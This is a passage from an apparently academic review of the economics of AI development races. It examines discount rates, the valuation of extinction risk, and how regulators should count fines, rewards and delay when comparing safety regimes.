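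The British Treasury has used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, based on δ = 0.5 per cent, μ = 1 and g = 2 per cent, plus 1 percentage point for catastrophic and other unpredictable risks. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a lower rate. It puts growth at 1.5 per cent and μ at 1.25, and subtracts half a point because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes saving for the future more valuable. That gives 1.875 per cent. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, the report settles on 2 per cent and adds 1 point for the risk of an ordinary public project. The Treasury plans to cut its rate to 3 per cent, according to the radio station WDEZ, with details due in the budget on 28 October 2026.

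Modellers should check which risks an official discount rate covers before using it in a race model. The Treasury's 3.5 per cent includes an extra 1 per cent meant for dangers that appraisals normally leave out. A race model already includes the probability of disaster, so using the full rate may count the same danger twice.

Economists disagree most about δ. Ramsey thought it indefensible to give people's enjoyment less weight because it lies in the future, and many philosophers agree, since pain is just as bad when it happens later. Others reply that people do show some impatience, which a government should respect, and that with δ at zero the present generation could owe enormous sacrifices to the endless generations after it. Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5 per cent but admit that good evidence is scarce. The choice matters a great deal over a century but very little over 2.8 years. Setting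 δ to zero, which cuts a 3 per cent rate to 2.5 per cent, lowers the border in our example from 7.9 to 6.6 per cent.

A second disagreement is about whether to derive the rate from ethics or from markets. On climate change, Nicholas Stern's review for the British government used a δ close to zero and arrived at a rate of about 1.4 per cent, while William Nordhaus chose values that fit observed returns on capital, about 5.5 per cent. Some governments use the return that money would earn in private hands. HM Treasury notes that Britain did so until 2003. From 1969, Britain's nationalised industries had to test their investments at 10 per cent. The argument for this approach is that public money is wasted on a project that earns less than the money would elsewhere. One objection is that market returns reflect the preferences and wealth of today's investors, who are only some of the people affected.

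| Yearly discount rate | Safety is better above p = |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1.4% (Stern) | 0.04 |
| 3% (Freeman and Groom) | 0.08 |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | 0.14 |
| 10% (British industries, 1969) | 0.23 |
| 15.7% (matches the per-round average) | 0.33 |

With monthly rounds, the published border between the innovation and dilemma zones corresponds to a discount rate of almost 16 per cent a year, about five times what Freeman and Groom recommend. Longer rounds would narrow the difference. If each round lasted a year, the corresponding discount rate would be only 1.2 per cent, but the safe race would take a century.

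For races or benefits that last that long, a single discount rate is hard to justify. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. £1,000 received in 100 years is worth £370 today at the lower rate and £8 at the higher one. The average is £189, which corresponds to a constant rate of only 1.7 per cent, because the low rate contributes nearly all the value. This is one reason Freeman and Groom recommend 2.5 per cent from year 31 and 2.25 per cent from year 76.

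They advise against using a standard rate for projects that could transform the economy, because such a project can change g, which the formula takes as given. People may value an extra pound less if a race ends well and makes them much richer than if it ends in disaster and makes them poorer. The evaluator should instead calculate people's well-being under each outcome directly.

### Why a developer may be more impatient than society

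Companies usually need a higher return than a government does, because their investors want compensation for risk and pay tax on what they earn. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom note that governments don't face investors' taxes and frictions. They put the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, at about 5 per cent. If safe bonds yield 2 per cent, a company of average risk would need a return of about 7 per cent, and one with twice the average exposure to market risk would need about 12 per cent.

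In our monthly race, a 7 per cent rate puts the border at p = 0.17 and a 12 per cent rate puts it at 0.27. Suppose p is 0.12 and the two developers merge. This removes competition as a cause of unsafe development, but not impatience. If the merged company discounts at 7 per cent, it still skips the safety work, although society, discounting at 3 per cent, would prefer it to wait.

Part of a company's impatience comes from risks that matter less to everyone else. A start-up with a 10 per cent chance each year of running out of money has good reason to hurry, but if it fails, another developer may finish the work. Part also comes from risks that the public shares, so it would be wrong to treat all of a company's extra impatience as a market failure. Freeman and Groom find that the gap between market-based and welfare-based discount rates is now narrower than economists have often thought.

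### The people who wait

Discounting the prize measures what developers lose from delay. The people who would have used the technology may lose much more. Suppose the prize is a drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a month. The drug arrives 33 months later in the safe race, so about 33,000 people die whom it would have saved.

An unsafe race can also cause delay. If a disaster takes the drug off the market for everyone and developers have to start again safely, patients wait another 100 months. At p = 0.2, this delay causes 20,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 33,000 caused by doing the safety work the first time. The two are equal at p = 0.33, which is again the border 1 − 1/s, this time for a single prize. But if a disaster discredits the whole line of research for 50 years, the border drops to 0.06. An evaluator who wants to count patients therefore has to estimate both how likely a failure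 is and how long it would set the technology back. These figures exclude people whom the disaster injures directly.

The most ambitious estimate of the harm from delay is for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day and supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 per cent.

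Bostrom finds that the best delay is often a few years when waiting makes the launch safer. We can reproduce the mechanism with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Each year of waiting reduces the risk by less than the year before, while people keep dying at the same rate, so eventually another year does more harm than good.

| Best waiting time | No discounting | 3% a year |
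|---|---|---|
| Life after launch is as good as before | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Life after launch is ten times as good | 9.2 years | 4.0 years |

A higher discount rate always favours speed in our monthly race, but here it can favour either speed or delay. If life after launch is no better than before, the main gain from launching is centuries of extra life in the distant future. A higher rate shrinks that gain more than it shrinks the loss of the near-term years that a failed launch would destroy, so it favours delay. If life after launch is far better, a higher rate favours speed because waiting postpones the improvement. Bostrom reports the same reversal.

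These results count only the total years lived by people who are alive now. Critics point out that the reasoning behind the 97 per cent figure would equally justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept. Counting future generations can justify far longer delays, as Bostrom acknowledges. Even among people alive now, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. The daily death toll is a reason to estimate the harm done by delay, but it is only an upper limit on the deaths a technology could prevent, and most technologies would prevent a tiny fraction of them.

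### A check for published comparisons

A reader can check whether the time unit decides a published result by comparing how long the race lasts under each regime. If the length is the same, the unit can't change the ranking. In the experiment with volunteers, for example, the race lasted nine rounds on average whatever the players chose, so safety is better above p = 0.13 whether welfare is counted per round or per race.

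If the races differ in length, multiplying each per-round figure by its number of rounds gives the total per race. When this reverses the ranking and a single prize makes up most of the payoff, the discount rate at which the two regimes tie is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger total to the smaller, divided by the time saved. In the running example at p = 0.2, the expected prizes are 5,000 and 4,000 points, the logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, and the unsafe race saves 2.8 years if a round is a month, so the regimes tie at about 8 per cent a year. Anyone who measures welfare by developers' payoffs and recommends leaving that race unregulated needs to explain why society should discount at a higher rate, or show that another race will follow.

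## Valuing a chance of catastrophe

Discounting changes how much a prize counts, but it doesn't determine how bad a disaster is. In the Han race model, a disaster wipes out a developer's gains and leaves it with zero, the same as if it had never entered the race. That may describe a start-up that goes bankrupt, but not people who die in a disaster, because they lose the life they already had.

A second weakness of expected payoff is that it values a prize in proportion to its size, so when lives are at stake, a big enough prize can justify almost any chance of death. Few people would accept a 50% chance of dying for any sum of money. Economists therefore usually compare such gambles by expected utility, where utility measures how good life is at a given level of consumption and death has a utility of zero.

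### A tenfold gain against a chance of death

Suppose that life now is worth 6 units of utility and death 0. A new technology will either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or kill everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which this gamble is exactly as good as doing without the technology:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (utility now)/(utility after success).

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which was μ in Ramsey's discounting formula. Here we call it the curvature of utility, γ, and use the common formula

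u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption, equal to 1 today, and ū is a constant that makes today's utility 6. (At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c.)

| Curvature γ | Utility after a tenfold gain | Acceptable risk, tenfold gain | Acceptable risk, hundredfold gain | Acceptable risk, unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 15 | 60% | 94% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.3 | 28% | 43% | any risk below 100% |
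| 2 | 6.9 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound (7 at γ = 2), so even unlimited wealth adds little to a life already worth 6. Linear and logarithmic utility have no upper bound, so a large enough gain makes up for any risk short of certain death.

The data do not determine the right value of γ. The British discount-rate review used 1.25, which would make a risk of 23 per cent acceptable for the tenfold gain. But Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that this kind of formula uses the same number to describe how willing people are to shift consumption between years and how willing humanity is to risk its existence. Evidence about the first may be a poor guide to the second. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1.

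The technology also exposes everyone to the same risk, although people who consume more have more to lose. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 26 per cent risk for the tenfold gain, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6 per cent.

These figures compare the technology with no technology at all. A safety mandate usually offers the same technology later. In the running example with monthly rounds, the safe race takes 2.8 years longer. Suppose that an unsafe race kills everyone with probability p when it ends, that people would otherwise live another 40 years from that date, and that we don't discount. Waiting costs them the tenfold gain for 2.8 of those 40 years, so safety is better when

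p > (2.8/40) × highest acceptable risk.

That is 4.2 per cent with linear utility, 1.9 per cent with logarithmic utility, 0.9 per cent at γ = 2 and 0.5 per cent at γ = 3. The published border of the innovation zone is 33 per cent. If a disaster kills people who are not in the race, an evaluator who uses the 33 per cent border would leave some very dangerous races alone, whichever curvature is right.

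### Where the 6 comes from

The figure of 6 comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A typical American value for preventing one death is about $10 million. If the person saved is 40 and has 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average consumption of $40,000. In general, the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, is

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

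where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption.

The $10 million figure applies to small risks. Multiplying it by a 50 per cent chance of death gives the absurd result that a person would give up three times their consumption to avoid that risk. The utility function doesn't have this problem. At γ = 2, we calculate that people would give up 5.7 per cent of their consumption for life to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, and 75 per cent to avoid a 50 per cent risk.

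### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones imagines a planner who can run a dangerous AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. With a population of N and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare after T years of use is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

N and ρ multiply everything equally, so they don't affect the best T. One more year of use brings growth of g and an expected loss of δ × v(c), the chance of death times the value of life. The planner stops when the two are equal, at v(c) = g/δ. As people get richer, v(c) rises until the risk is no longer worth taking.

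With g = 10 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption:

| Curvature γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never starts. Jones admits that both risk figures are made up. The answer is fragile, because doubling a risk that nobody knows takes the logarithmic planner from 40 years of use to none.

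### Longer lives and later generations

A technology that makes people rich might also cure diseases. Jones's second model allows for this. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction and then raises growth to 10 per cent or makes consumption infinite at once. Welfare is the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date, which for γ above 1 comes to

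U = N₀ × [ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/((γ − 1)(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g))],

where N₀ is the starting population, b the birth rate and m the death rate. The highest acceptable risk is again 1 minus welfare without AI divided by welfare with it. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 per cent.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
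|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3 and the death rate is unchanged, the acceptable risks are lower than in the tenfold example, mainly because people get richer without AI too. At these values of γ, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. By Jones's formula, it would justify a risk of about 26 per cent at γ = 2 even if growth stayed at 2 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and the loss from extinction is also measured in years of life. Leaving out medical benefits may therefore make a dangerous technology look much worse than it is, but assuming them without evidence can justify very large risks.

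Giving more weight to later generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 to −0.45 per cent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if the death rate stays the same, because extinction would destroy a longer future. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Welfare is roughly proportional to 1/(ρ − b + m), where m is the death rate, and halving m cuts the denominator from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent, so welfare rises about elevenfold.

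Part of this result comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But Jones gets a similar result with a constant number of births and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, so an evaluator who adds up utility would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject either adding up utility or the idea that extinction is no worse than the loss of that many life-years.

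### What a lower risk is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses whether to use AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what share of its income, s, society should spend on making it safer. At the best level,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is now a one-off risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a person's remaining life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend a little under 2 per cent of its income.

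Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. He assumes that the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of its income every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67 per cent. The figure is so high because avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million, while American income per person is only about $85,000.

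The best share is sensitive to how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured, and to the size of the original risk. It falls to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to zero if the original risk is 0.1 per cent. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, the best share averages 8.1 per cent, but it is zero in a third of the draws.

These calculations include only people now alive. If they also include one future generation as large as the present one, with each future life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best share rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

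Jones models a decision-maker with no rivals. Jones notes that AI companies' choices greatly affect everyone else and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, but does not say which policy to choose.

### Reporting only the probability of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* models the rivals that Jones leaves out, but it doesn't measure what people stand to gain or lose. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues report only the probability of disaster.

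This is enough for some comparisons. In the earlier example with two teams, the probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent when no team knows how capable any team is. It rises to 67 per cent when each team knows its own capability, or everyone's, because teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have more reason to cut corners. In this model, requiring companies to publish their progress would therefore do harm.

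But a regulator can't tell from the probability alone whether either race is better than no race, because some team always builds the AI in the model, and the model assigns no value to life without it. In the tenfold example, an evaluator with linear utility would accept the race with a 50 per cent risk and refuse the one with a 67 per cent risk. With any of the other curvatures in the table, both races are worse than doing without AI. The regulator also can't tell from the probability how long a delay, or how much money, a reduction from 67 to 50 per cent would be worth.

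Researchers still use the probability of catastrophe as a measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to rank rules for dividing computing power. At full speed the probability is 75 per cent. A rule that diverts computing power from customers to safety research lowers it to 51 per cent if installed computing power grows eightfold during the dangerous period, and to 25 per cent if it grows 64-fold. This ranking is easier to defend because the rules must all meet the same deadline and the same limits on lost customer service, which holds some of the other losses constant.

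### Races in which winning makes people rich

Jones's planner model and the race model by Armstrong and colleagues are both peer-reviewed. The planner model appeared as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and the race model appeared in *AI and Society*. Models that combine a race with the value of life are newer, and most are drafts or working papers.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student thesis still in draft, directly combines the trade-off between growth and existential risk with a race. Two teams choose how intensively to use AI, and each unit of use brings growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, as in Jones. The team with the higher total of capability and AI use wins, and the loser receives a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption. The leader can win safely only if the follower doesn't think overtaking is worth the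 extra danger. Otherwise the leader has to use more AI, until everyone is so rich that the follower would rather lose than add to the risk of death.

With logarithmic utility, b = 0.3 and a lead of 1.8 units, three ways of scoring the same outcomes each rank a different outcome first. We calculated the expected consumption ourselves.

| | No AI | Planner's optimum | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption if people survive | 1 | 55 | 1.2 million |
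| Probability of survival | 100% | 67% | 25% |
| Expected consumption | 1 | 37 | 290,000 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

An evaluator who uses expected consumption would choose the race, while one who looks only at survival would ban AI. One who uses expected utility would rank some AI without a race first, a ban second and the race last. (The draft gives the two lower survival figures as 0.67% and 0.25%, but its formulas give 67% and 25%.)

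We can also use the measure to estimate what a regime might achieve. If an agreement to share the gains cut the loser's sacrifice from 30 to 20 per cent of consumption, we calculate that expected utility in the race would rise from 4.9 to 6.5, close to the planner's optimum. With a lead of at least 3.6 units, the race would reach the optimum without any agreement.

Some of Currie's other results depend on the assumption that rich teams become cautious. For example, faster growth makes the race less intense because even the loser expects to be rich, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. Currie doubts that this argument would persuade China to stop competing with the United States. A team that cares about power for its own sake, or expects a rival to destroy it, would have no such reason to hold back.

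A race can go too far even if no one is risk-averse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two risk-neutral firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm has gone, the greater the danger of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' income. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, so it has something to lose, unlike a developer in the Han race model.

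If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where one more step, with the rival standing still, would raise a firm's income by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster from that step. The race goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never started. For example, suppose the firms divide a fixed income, a firm's share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × lead)), and the danger per step is 0.1 per cent times the number of steps already taken. The race then ends after 16 to 50 steps, with a total probability of disaster between 12 and 71 per cent. The two firms together would do best to stop at the start, because their combined income never grows.

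A regulator's options for reducing this risk depend on what the firms know. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm would rather wait to see its rival stop than stop first. Only very fast detection makes an early stop by both firms stable again. A transparency rule that speeds up detection, but not by enough, could therefore lower welfare.

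Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at the number of firms instead. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the winning AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. In this model, mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments raise welfare only under some conditions.

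### Extinction, future people and tiny probabilities

Under Jones's measure, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certainty that 10 per cent of people die. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, and with eight billion people the expected number of deaths is 800 million. As Jones acknowledges, many people still think the risk of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have children. An evaluator who agrees has to add a separate value for the generations that would never exist.

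How large that value should be is a hard ethical question. One view is that people who are never born lose nothing, since there is nobody to be worse off. Another is that a good life is worth having whenever it takes place, so preventing billions of them is a great loss. If the second view is right and the future could hold 100 trillion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average. A regulator who accepted this reasoning could demand almost any sacrifice from people alive today based on a probability that nobody can check.

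Ignoring all probabilities below some limit would avoid this, but it could also lead a regulator to ignore a large risk made up of many small ones. Shulman and Thornley suggest a more practical solution in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on an argument for extreme sacrifice, and doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's figure of 15.8 per cent, calculated without giving any weight to future people, supports the same conclusion.

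The future may also be worth less than such totals suggest. *Summary: High risk, low reward* (Harris, 2023) presents the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to the idea that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then 4. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to 5, a gain of only 1, because the later risks remain. At a risk of 1 per cent per century the gain is still 1, from 99 to 100. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), when welfare is measured by adding up the utility of all generations, a yearly extinction risk works like a higher discount rate, so people who believe that risk is high have less reason to invest in the future.

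The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary. If this century's risk is 20 per cent and every later century's is 0.1 per cent, removing this century's risk raises the expected length of the future from 800 to 1,000 centuries. So the value of making one race safer depends on what comes after it, which a model of a single race can't show.

Finally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that many models assume stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, progress may bring remedies sooner, and it makes societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. In our comparison, if existing dangers carry a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone until the new technology removes them, the 2.8 years of delay add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of the safe race. At γ = 2, the safe race is then better than the unsafe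 one only when p is above about 1.5 per cent, instead of 0.9 per cent.

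## Counting what the regulation itself costs

A regime that makes disasters rarer also costs something to run. Subtracting that cost from the total payoff gives net welfare:

net welfare = total payoff of everyone counted − what the institution spends.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*. They assume that rewards come from an outside budget, so paying them doesn't reduce the players' other income. The money still comes from someone, usually taxpayers, so the sum should include it.

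Most work on net welfare uses the donation game, which is simpler than a race. A player who cooperates gives up c to provide another player with a larger benefit, b. A player who defects gives up nothing and provides no benefit. Cooperation resembles safe development in the dilemma zone, since the player gives something up but the group is better off.

### Fines, rewards and where the money goes

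Suppose 40 of 50 players cooperate, with b = 2 and c = 1. Each cooperator adds b − c = 1 point, so welfare is 40. Now suppose an institution spends one point on each player it rewards or punishes. We hold behaviour fixed to isolate the costs.

| Scheme | Players' total payoff | Spending | Revenue | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Reward for cooperators, all of it arrives | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
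| Reward for cooperators, 70% arrives | 68 | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Punishment that destroys 1 point per defector | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Fine of 1 point per defector, collected as revenue | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A reward that arrives in full is a transfer and leaves welfare unchanged. If administration uses up 30 per cent of a 40-point reward, the group is 12 points worse off. A defector loses as much from a one-point fine as from a punishment that destroys one point, but the fine gives the institution a point to spend on something else.

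This difference can reverse the comparison between rewards and punishments. The leaky reward beats the destructive punishment by 28 to 20 but loses to the fine by 30 to 28. An evaluator who treats every fine as a loss will therefore be biased towards rewards. A payment to the treasury is a transfer, but a prison sentence, a forced delay or the scrapping of equipment is a real loss. The cost of catching the offender is a loss in both cases.

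The number of cooperators matters too, because the total cost of rewards rises as more people comply, while the total cost of punishment falls. With 45 cooperators, welfare is 31.5 under the leaky reward and 35 under the destructive punishment.

The scheme that costs the institution least can produce less welfare than a more expensive one. Nguyen and colleagues consider an institution that either rewards all cooperators or punishes all defectors, whichever costs less. With 40 cooperators and no administrative losses on rewards, it would punish, because punishing costs 10 points and rewarding costs 40. If the punishment destroys value, choosing it over rewards lowers welfare from 40 to 20.

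Papers also define efficiency in different ways. We assumed that when the institution pays 1 point, the recipient gets 0.7. In their paper on cooperation and welfare, Han and colleagues assume that the recipient gets 1 point and the institution pays 1/0.7, or 1.43. By that definition, welfare under the leaky reward is 22.9 instead of 28.

### When more cooperation means less welfare

Han and colleagues simulated 50 players with these same payoffs, who copy one another by the Fermi rule. In their first set of simulations, players reward or punish each other. Peer punishers and peer rewarders both cooperate, then give up 1 point, punishers to reduce a defector's payoff and rewarders to raise another cooperator's. The change in the other player's payoff ranged from 0 to 5 points.

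Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward produced higher welfare in most cases. Making punishment more powerful usually lowered welfare. At a ratio of five, each punishment takes one point from the punisher and five from the defector, destroying six in total, while each reward creates a net four points. Two rewarders who meet earn five points each, compared with one each for two ordinary cooperators.

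Part of the advantage of reward therefore depends on assuming that a gift is worth more to the receiver than to the giver. That may be true of a safety technique that one developer explains to another, but it is hardly true of money, so the result only weakly supports government subsidies.

In the second set, an outside institution funds the incentives. Rewards and punishments of equal strength then lead to the same amount of cooperation, because they widen the gap between a cooperator's payoff and a defector's equally. But Han and colleagues find that rewards produce positive welfare over a much wider range than punishments, which do so only if a defector loses more than 2 points for each point the institution spends.

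They also find that the incentive that maximizes welfare can leave cooperation well below 100 per cent. With a reward of efficiency 0.7, welfare peaks when each cooperator receives about 1.2 points, and about 50 per cent of players cooperate. With punishment of efficiency 3, welfare peaks at a penalty of about 1.6 points, and about 80 per cent cooperate.

These figures need some caution because the preprint's formulas divide the players' payoffs by 50 to get an average but don't divide the institution's spending. Taken literally, the formulas would make a reward of 1.2 points look disastrous, so the reported results presumably use the same unit for both.

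We tried to reproduce the two peaks with a formula for cooperation that the same group published later. If new strategies appear only rarely, the long-run share of cooperators is

1/(1 + e^(−β(N − 1)(k − c − b/(N − 1)))),

where k is the reward or penalty that reaches each player. With β = 0.1, as in the simulations, the leaky reward does best at about 1.3 points, where 80 per cent cooperate. The general finding therefore holds, although our share of cooperators is higher. An institution that loses 30 per cent of every reward shouldn't pay for the last few cooperators.

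We could not reproduce the peak for punishment. By our calculation, punishment of efficiency 3 gives a welfare of 0.81 per player at a penalty of 1.6 and almost 1, the maximum, at a penalty of 3. A strong threat leaves hardly anyone to punish, so punishment reduces welfare very little. Occasional new defectors would lower these figures slightly but would not produce a peak at 1.6. The same reasoning applies to less efficient punishment, so we also doubt the claim that punishment must be highly efficient to give positive welfare.

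### Welfare during the change and welfare afterwards

A theorem in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* implies that there is a limit to how large a reward should be, even when it is a pure transfer and recipients get everything the institution spends. Welfare rises with the size of the reward up to a single best value and falls beyond it. This is surprising because a transfer costs society nothing, and a larger one always produces more cooperation in the long run.

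The answer lies in which periods the paper counts. It starts with a population in which one player behaves differently from all the others. It then adds up welfare at every step until one behaviour has taken over, and stops. For the donation game, the result is

(N²/2) × (f/g) × (b − c − (1 − a)θ).

θ is what the institution spends on each cooperator, and a is the fraction of that spending that reaches the cooperator. The last bracket is the net gain from one cooperator in one step. The rest, (N²/2)(f/g), is the expected number of cooperators summed over all steps before takeover. The ratio f/g depends on how strongly the payoffs favour one behaviour over the other.

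With 50 players, b = 2, c = 1, a pure transfer and strong imitation (β = 10), the printed formulas give:

| Reward per cooperator | f/g | Welfare added up until takeover | Long-run share of cooperators | Long-run welfare per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 5,600 | 0% | 0 |
| About 1.04, where neither behaviour has an advantage | 8.96 | 11,200 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 5.48 | 6,800 | 100% | 50 |

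When the reward is 2, cooperators take over quickly and the welfare total stops accumulating early. When the reward is 1.04, the number of cooperators drifts up and down for a long time, and every step adds to the total. The measure therefore assigns less welfare to faster success. It is highest at a reward of about 1.05, just above the point of no advantage.

The long-run average uses the stationary distribution, so it includes the time after everyone has started cooperating. By this measure, a larger transfer never lowers welfare, which levels off at 50 points per step. Han and colleagues found the same levelling-off when they simulated a pure transfer. The theorem is correct for the quantity the paper defines, but a regulator who wants developers to remain safe should use the long-run average.

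A second theorem in the paper shows that the best incentive is either zero or close to the amount that just offsets the cost of cooperating. With efficiency 0.7, that means spending about 1.49 points per cooperator. For leaky rewards, the best incentive is nearly the same under the long-run average when imitation is strong, because the institution should spend just enough for cooperation to prevail and any further spending is partly wasted.

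The comparison between reward and punishment doesn't survive. For incentives of equal efficiency, the paper proves that reward beats punishment for any given spending per target, if efficiency exceeds

(N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1).

For 50 players, the threshold is only about 10 per cent. The paper treats defectors' losses as destroyed. If we count them as revenue instead, the threshold rises to just 18 per cent, so the treatment of fines alone doesn't explain the result.

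The main reason is again that the count stops at takeover. While behaviours are mixed, there are always defectors to punish. Once everyone cooperates, punishment costs only the monitoring, but a leaky reward keeps losing money on every player. In the long-run average with efficiency 0.7, punishment gives higher welfare than reward when more than 85 per cent of players cooperate, or 77 per cent if the institution keeps the fines.

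### Fines and rewards in the running example

In the Han race model, an incentive has to change which behaviour takes over. At p = 0.6, unsafe development wins the risk-dominance comparison by 91.76 to 51.6. A fine on unsafe developers counts twice in that comparison, once for each kind of rival, so it must exceed about 20.1 points per round to reverse the result. We assume developers pay the fine even after a disaster, for example from a deposit.

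A fine of 21 would therefore make safety take over, and welfare would rise from 30.8 to 51 per developer per round. In the long run, almost nobody pays the fine. The remaining cost is inspection, which has to be less than the gain of 20.2 points for the regulation to raise welfare overall. If inspectors catch only half of the unsafe developers, the fine has to be 42.

A reward of 21 points for every safe developer changes behaviour just as much, but all developers collect it in every round. If 70 per cent of the money reaches them, the government spends 30 points per developer to deliver 21. Net welfare is 42, still well above 30.8. The reward raises welfare as long as at least 51 per cent of the money reaches developers, if we again leave out the cost of inspection.

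At p = 0.2, in the innovation zone, a fine of 21 is too small to stop developers from skipping safety work, and each keeps 40.6 points after paying it. An evaluator who treats the fine as a loss would report a welfare of 40.6 and conclude that a safety mandate, at 51, would be an improvement. If the evaluator counts the revenue, welfare is 61.6 before inspection costs, and the mandate would lower it by more than 10 points.

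### Changing the speed of rivals

Developers can also pressure one another without exchanging money. In their paper on incentives in the race, Han and colleagues let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. This takes effort, so the punisher slows down too.

Suppose that punisher and rival each lose x steps per round. In a short race, we find that punishers prevail over unsafe developers when p is above roughly 1 − 1/(3s − 2x). (The printed formula multiplies two terms where the paper's own derivation requires dividing them.) With s = 1.5, this gives:

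| Speed that each loses | Punishers prevail above p = |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.125 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

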